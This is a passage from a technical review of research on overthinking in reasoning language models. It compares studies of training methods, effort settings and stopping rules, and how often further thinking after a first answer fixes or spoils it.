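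Truncating outliers accounted for only a small part of that kind of reduction. In a version with a looser length limit, the full recipe brought the average response down to 5,151 tokens, with 52.2% accuracy. Without outlier truncation, it reached 6,879 tokens and 51.5%. More than four fifths of the reduction therefore came from the rest of the training, which included a hard cap of 8,000 tokens per response. Zhang and colleagues saw ordinary GRPO shorten responses in the same way at first, because responses that exceeded the cap earned no reward, but length then gradually increased again. On a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the strict 4,000-token version reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 72.4% to 65.3%, while the looser version kept it at 73.2% with 60% fewer tokens.

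Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, used a search procedure called SAGE to find some of their good examples. SAGE extends several lines of reasoning one step at a time and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token, the same quantity that SimPO uses as its score. It stops when one of the remaining lines reaches the end of the thinking stage. Responses found this way tend to be shorter and more accurate than ordinary samples. In SAGE-RL, two of the eight responses in each training group come from this search and the other six from normal sampling.

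SAGE-RL is otherwise the same as ordinary GRPO, so this comparison is cleaner than most. On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started at 91.6% accuracy with 3,871 tokens. It reached 92.0% with 3,219 tokens after ordinary GRPO, and 93.0% with 2,141 after SAGE-RL. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the four models, improved from 94.4% to 95.0% with 47% fewer tokens. On the harder AIME 2025, it used 45% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%, and on OlympiadBench its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Huang and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as comprehensive, which is more accurate for the weaker models than for Qwen3-8B.

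Higher accuracy after reinforcement learning does not show that brevity itself helps, because the models were also being trained on mathematics, and ordinary GRPO raised accuracy too. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. *Anti-Length Shift* warns that the best models have already had so much training that public data can hardly improve them further.

### Thinking length in current models

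Chen and colleagues wanted the model to decide when to stop, without a budget from the user. Leading models now combine the model's own decision with user control. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and how much, and recommends it for work that mixes trivial and complex requests. Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can't switch it off or set a fixed number of thinking tokens. They choose an effort level instead, which Anthropic recommends as the way to control how deeply a model thinks.

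OpenAI offers a similar setting, with levels from "none" to "max" depending on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists "low" as the lowest level, so that model is always allowed some reasoning. According to OpenAI's model guide, GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model, still accepts "none" and defaults to "medium".

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort levels the model not only thinks longer but also reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more of its work. Chen and colleagues decided how much checking to encourage when they chose their training examples, whereas a developer using Claude can ask for more or less with each request.

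## Is thinking after the first correct answer wasted?

Chen et al. measure waste using the correct answers, which the model doesn't have. When it reaches its first answer, it can't be sure that answer is right. Suppose its first answers are right 90% of the time, and checking corrects half of the mistakes without changing any right answers. Then 19 out of 20 checks change nothing, but checking raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. Outcome efficiency would still count the check as waste whenever the first answer was right.

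Whether a model should have stopped depends on how many mistakes its later solutions fix and how many right answers they change to wrong ones, so a low efficiency score is not enough to decide the question.

### How often later solutions change the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, came closest to repeating the original measurement. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of competition mathematics, including MATH500 and two years of the AIME. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and people who checked a sample of these labels accepted 94% of them. The researchers call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

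More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. Mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These are shares of reflections, not of problems, and a response with seven candidate answers has six reflections, of which perhaps one can be the correction that matters. Comparing each response's first answer with its final one is more informative. By that comparison, reflections added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. (The averages in the paper's appendix imply a somewhat lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

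The accuracy gained after the first answer is small relative to the extra text, but larger relative to the number of wrong first answers. On MATH500, 92.2% of Qwen3-8B's first answers were right, compared with 97.4% of its final answers, so the later text removed two thirds of the errors. On AIME 2024, the same model gained only 0.4 points. Part of the MATH500 gain may come from labeling errors. If the labeling model misread a correct first answer as wrong, the later text would appear to have fixed a mistake. This is more likely on MATH500, because its fractions and formulas are easier to misread than the AIME's whole numbers.

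Kang and colleagues also tested a way to stop the model early that doesn't require the correct answer. They trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's thinking at the first candidate answer, which cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model that uses only the question to determine whether thinking continues to the third candidate. With both, token use fell by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points, even though most of the discarded reflections were redundant.

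Another result supports Chen et al.'s claim about easy problems. Qwen3-8B produced 6.9 candidate answers per response on MATH500 but only 3.7 on AIME 2025. Six of the eight models produced more candidates on MATH500 than on either AIME set. The other two, gpt-oss-20b and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, produced slightly fewer.

Models would waste less thinking if they rechecked their answers only when they were wrong. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, examined 1,000 responses from Qwen3-1.7B and forced an answer just before each paragraph that opened with a sign of doubt, such as "Wait". The forced answer was already right in 42.6% of cases, and in 97% of those the check left it unchanged. In the other 57.4%, the answer was still wrong, so further checking was justified. A classifier that read the model's internal state could predict fairly well which checks would fix something, ranking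 a useful check above a useless one about 84% of the time. But neither of the two methods Vitenko tried for suppressing only the useless checks improved the trade-off between length and accuracy.

### What the extra solutions teach

Redundant solutions may be more useful as training data than as output. Kang and colleagues took correct responses from reasoning models and cut them off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The original model then ended the thinking in each shortened response and gave a final answer, so that the examples did not break off abruptly. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two conventional models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these responses.

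Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest examples covered 6,754 questions and the set with the longest only 3,405. Models trained on the longest examples were still more accurate. With responses from Qwen3-8B, cutting at the sixth answer gave 4.05 points more accuracy than cutting at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. With responses from DeepSeek-R1, the split was 2.65 and 1.15. The trained models also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response.

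The researchers suggest that the extra solutions show a model several ways to solve the same problem. Raising the share of responses that contained a corrected mistake from zero to 100% did not make the trained models better at correcting their own mistakes.

This suggests that training on shortened responses may be risky, because text that looks useless in an answer may still help a model learn. But it does not contradict Chen et al.'s training results. Kang's group was teaching conventional models to reason at length, whereas QwQ-32B-Preview could already do so and mainly learned from preference pairs how long to continue. The risk is greater for a developer who uses First-Correct Solutions to turn a conventional model into a reasoning model.

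### Can more thinking spoil a right answer?

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, judge later solutions much more harshly than Kang's group does. They conclude that the first solution is usually the best and that later ones do more harm than good. Across five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, later solutions replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of the cases counted and corrected a wrong first answer in 0.9% to 7.1%.

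Those percentages are not shares of all responses, because they exclude cases in which the first and later solutions were both right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the table lists 15.5% spoiled, 5.4% repaired and 79.1% wrong throughout. The paper reports elsewhere that the model answers 61.1% of that test correctly. If the same accuracy applies here, the three categories cover about 41% of all responses, which means later solutions spoiled a right answer in about 6.4% of responses and repaired a wrong one in 2.2%, a net loss of roughly four points. Kang and colleagues, however, found that the same model gained 2.9 points on this test between its first answer and its last.

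A length limit could explain some of the disagreement. Jiang's group capped responses at 16,000 tokens when testing their own method. If the cap also applied to these counts, a model that found the right answer but hit the cap while checking it would look as if further thinking had made its answer wrong. Qwen3-8B averaged about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025 in Kang's stopping experiment, where its accuracy was also higher, at 70.8%. The two groups may also be comparing different things, since Kang's group looked at the model's final answer and Jiang's looked at the later solutions.

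Another result in *FoE* fits poorly with a large net loss. In one experiment, the researchers used only the part of their method that discards later solutions. This part stops the model once repeated prompts for an answer agree, which may not be exactly where the first solution ends. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in each of 35 combinations of model and test. If later solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by four points, discarding them should have raised it by more than 0.2. (The 0.2 figure is itself odd, because the paper describes three runs per test, and an average over three runs of 30 AIME questions can change only in steps of 1.1 points.) Kang's small net gain is the better supported result for mathematics.

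Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish between verbose overthinking, in which a model keeps its right answer as it continues reasoning, and harmful overthinking, in which it loses that answer. They made the model answer after every line of reasoning and recorded when it was first right. Most of their tests used models that read images as well as text, but they found the same pattern with text alone. Qwen3 answered 55.8% of GPQA questions correctly, and would have reached 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first right answer.

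That 22-point gap probably overstates the harm. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's responses averaged 125 lines, so a model that wavers between options has many chances to reach the right one by chance. The researchers reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without listed options (24% of solved cases against 11%), the opposite of what lucky guessing would produce. This is a fair answer for the image-and-text models they compared, but it doesn't show how much of the GPQA gap is due to luck.

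Sampling new continuations from the same point gives a cleaner measurement of how often further thinking loses a correct answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 379 points in MATH500 responses where a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correct answer. They chose the points without looking at how the responses ended, then sampled four continuations from each. The model lost the correct answer in 3.6% of continuations on average. It never did so at 348 of the 379 points, and most of the losses came from a handful of problems.

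All 379 points started with a right answer, so continuing could only lower accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues followed all the responses still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for the small model and 20.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy among unfinished responses still fell over the same range, because the model had finished the easy problems and only hard ones remained. A decline in accuracy as responses get longer is therefore weak evidence that models change right answers to wrong ones.

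In the same study, the researchers directly tested whether checking protects an answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to admit an error and proposed a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When allowed to continue thinking, it ended with the right answer in 93.6% of continuations, compared with 94.4% without the false admission. The extra thinking was well worth the computation in this test, since a program that stopped the model right after the inserted sentence would usually have preserved the mistake.

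### How much could perfect stopping gain?

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* gives the largest estimate of waste. The study covers six models on AIME problems, MATH500, GPQA Diamond and programming tasks. For each response, the researchers found the earliest point at which making the model stop and answer gave the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower at the end than at that point.

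Nobody can know the best point to stop while the model is still thinking. Picking it afterwards also exaggerates the loss from further thinking, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose a model wavers between two options, so that its real chance of being right is always 50%. With 20 measuring points and 16 answers at each, the best point would score around 73% by luck alone. Full thinking would then seem to lower accuracy by about 23 points, even though the model's real chance of being right had stayed the same.

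The study's robustness checks show this effect. With 4 answers per point instead of 16, the estimated loss was 11.1 points. It fell to 9.9 with 8 answers, 9.3 with 12 and 9.0 with 16. Because it was still falling at 16, the true figure is probably below 9.0. The 64.3% also counts a whole response as overthinking if the model never solves the question, because accuracy is then zero everywhere and the earliest "best" point is the very beginning.

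The loss also varies greatly by subject. It was 17.0 points on GPQA Diamond, where wavering between options is most likely, and 12.4 on programming. On MATH500 it was only 1.8, even though 78.8% of the thinking came after the best point. Zhou, Rong and Lin found a similar loss with a different method. On the harder MATH500 problems, a perfect stopping rule with access to the answers would have gained 1.8 points for the small model and 2.5 for the larger one, while saving 39% of the tokens. Late thinking on school mathematics therefore rarely lowers accuracy, and its main drawback is the expense.

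Even without improving accuracy, perfect stopping would still save most of the tokens. Across all four subjects, an ideal rule that chose a stopping point for each response could match the accuracy of full thinking with 14.2% of the tokens. With more tokens, it could reach about 81% accuracy, against 72.3% for full thinking. An ideal rule that set one limit per question would need 35.0% of the tokens to match full thinking and could reach about 76%.

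Practical methods fall well short. The researchers adapted three published ones, and each did worse than the ideal for its type. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 versions of stopping rules on the small model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. One that stopped when successive answers agreed cut the average response from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. In the image-and-text tests by Caldarella and colleagues, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for two lines cut length by 70% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. These rules can stop on a wrong answer because they check only whether the answer is stable.

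### Why models overthink, and when they give up too soon

A quick first guess may be one cause of the thinking after the first answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made models answer 64 times without thinking and compared these guesses with the answer the model reached by reasoning. Where the guesses differed more from that answer, responses were 21% to 43% longer in the tabulated tests, which range from counting letters to AIME problems. The reasoning before the first answer hardly changed in length, so harder questions probably do not explain the difference.

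To test the cause, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model produced its first answer. This shortened the later reasoning by 31% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. They conclude that rereading the question brings back the model's first guess, which it then keeps trying to reconcile with its result. But deleting the question also makes the result harder to check, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the guess. More convincingly, training the model to make wrong guesses increased overthinking, while training it to make accurate ones reduced it.

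*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* describes how models overthink rather than what triggers it. Its analysis tool, TRACE, breaks a response into small thoughts and maps how they relate. The main patterns were too much verification and too much exploration of alternatives. These need different remedies, because a model that keeps verifying already has an answer, while a model that keeps exploring may still be looking for one.

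A model can also make the opposite mistake and repeatedly drop promising lines of reasoning too early, as in the response with 25 thoughts. Wang and colleagues call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. To counter it, they make words that signal a change of approach less probable while the model is writing. A simple penalty on length could make underthinking worse, because following a good idea to the end also takes tokens.

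Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *OptimalThinkingBench* to measure both overthinking and underthinking. One half has easy questions, where a model loses credit for thinking at length, and the other has hard problems, where long thinking helps. A model that always thinks at length, or never does, can do well on only one half.
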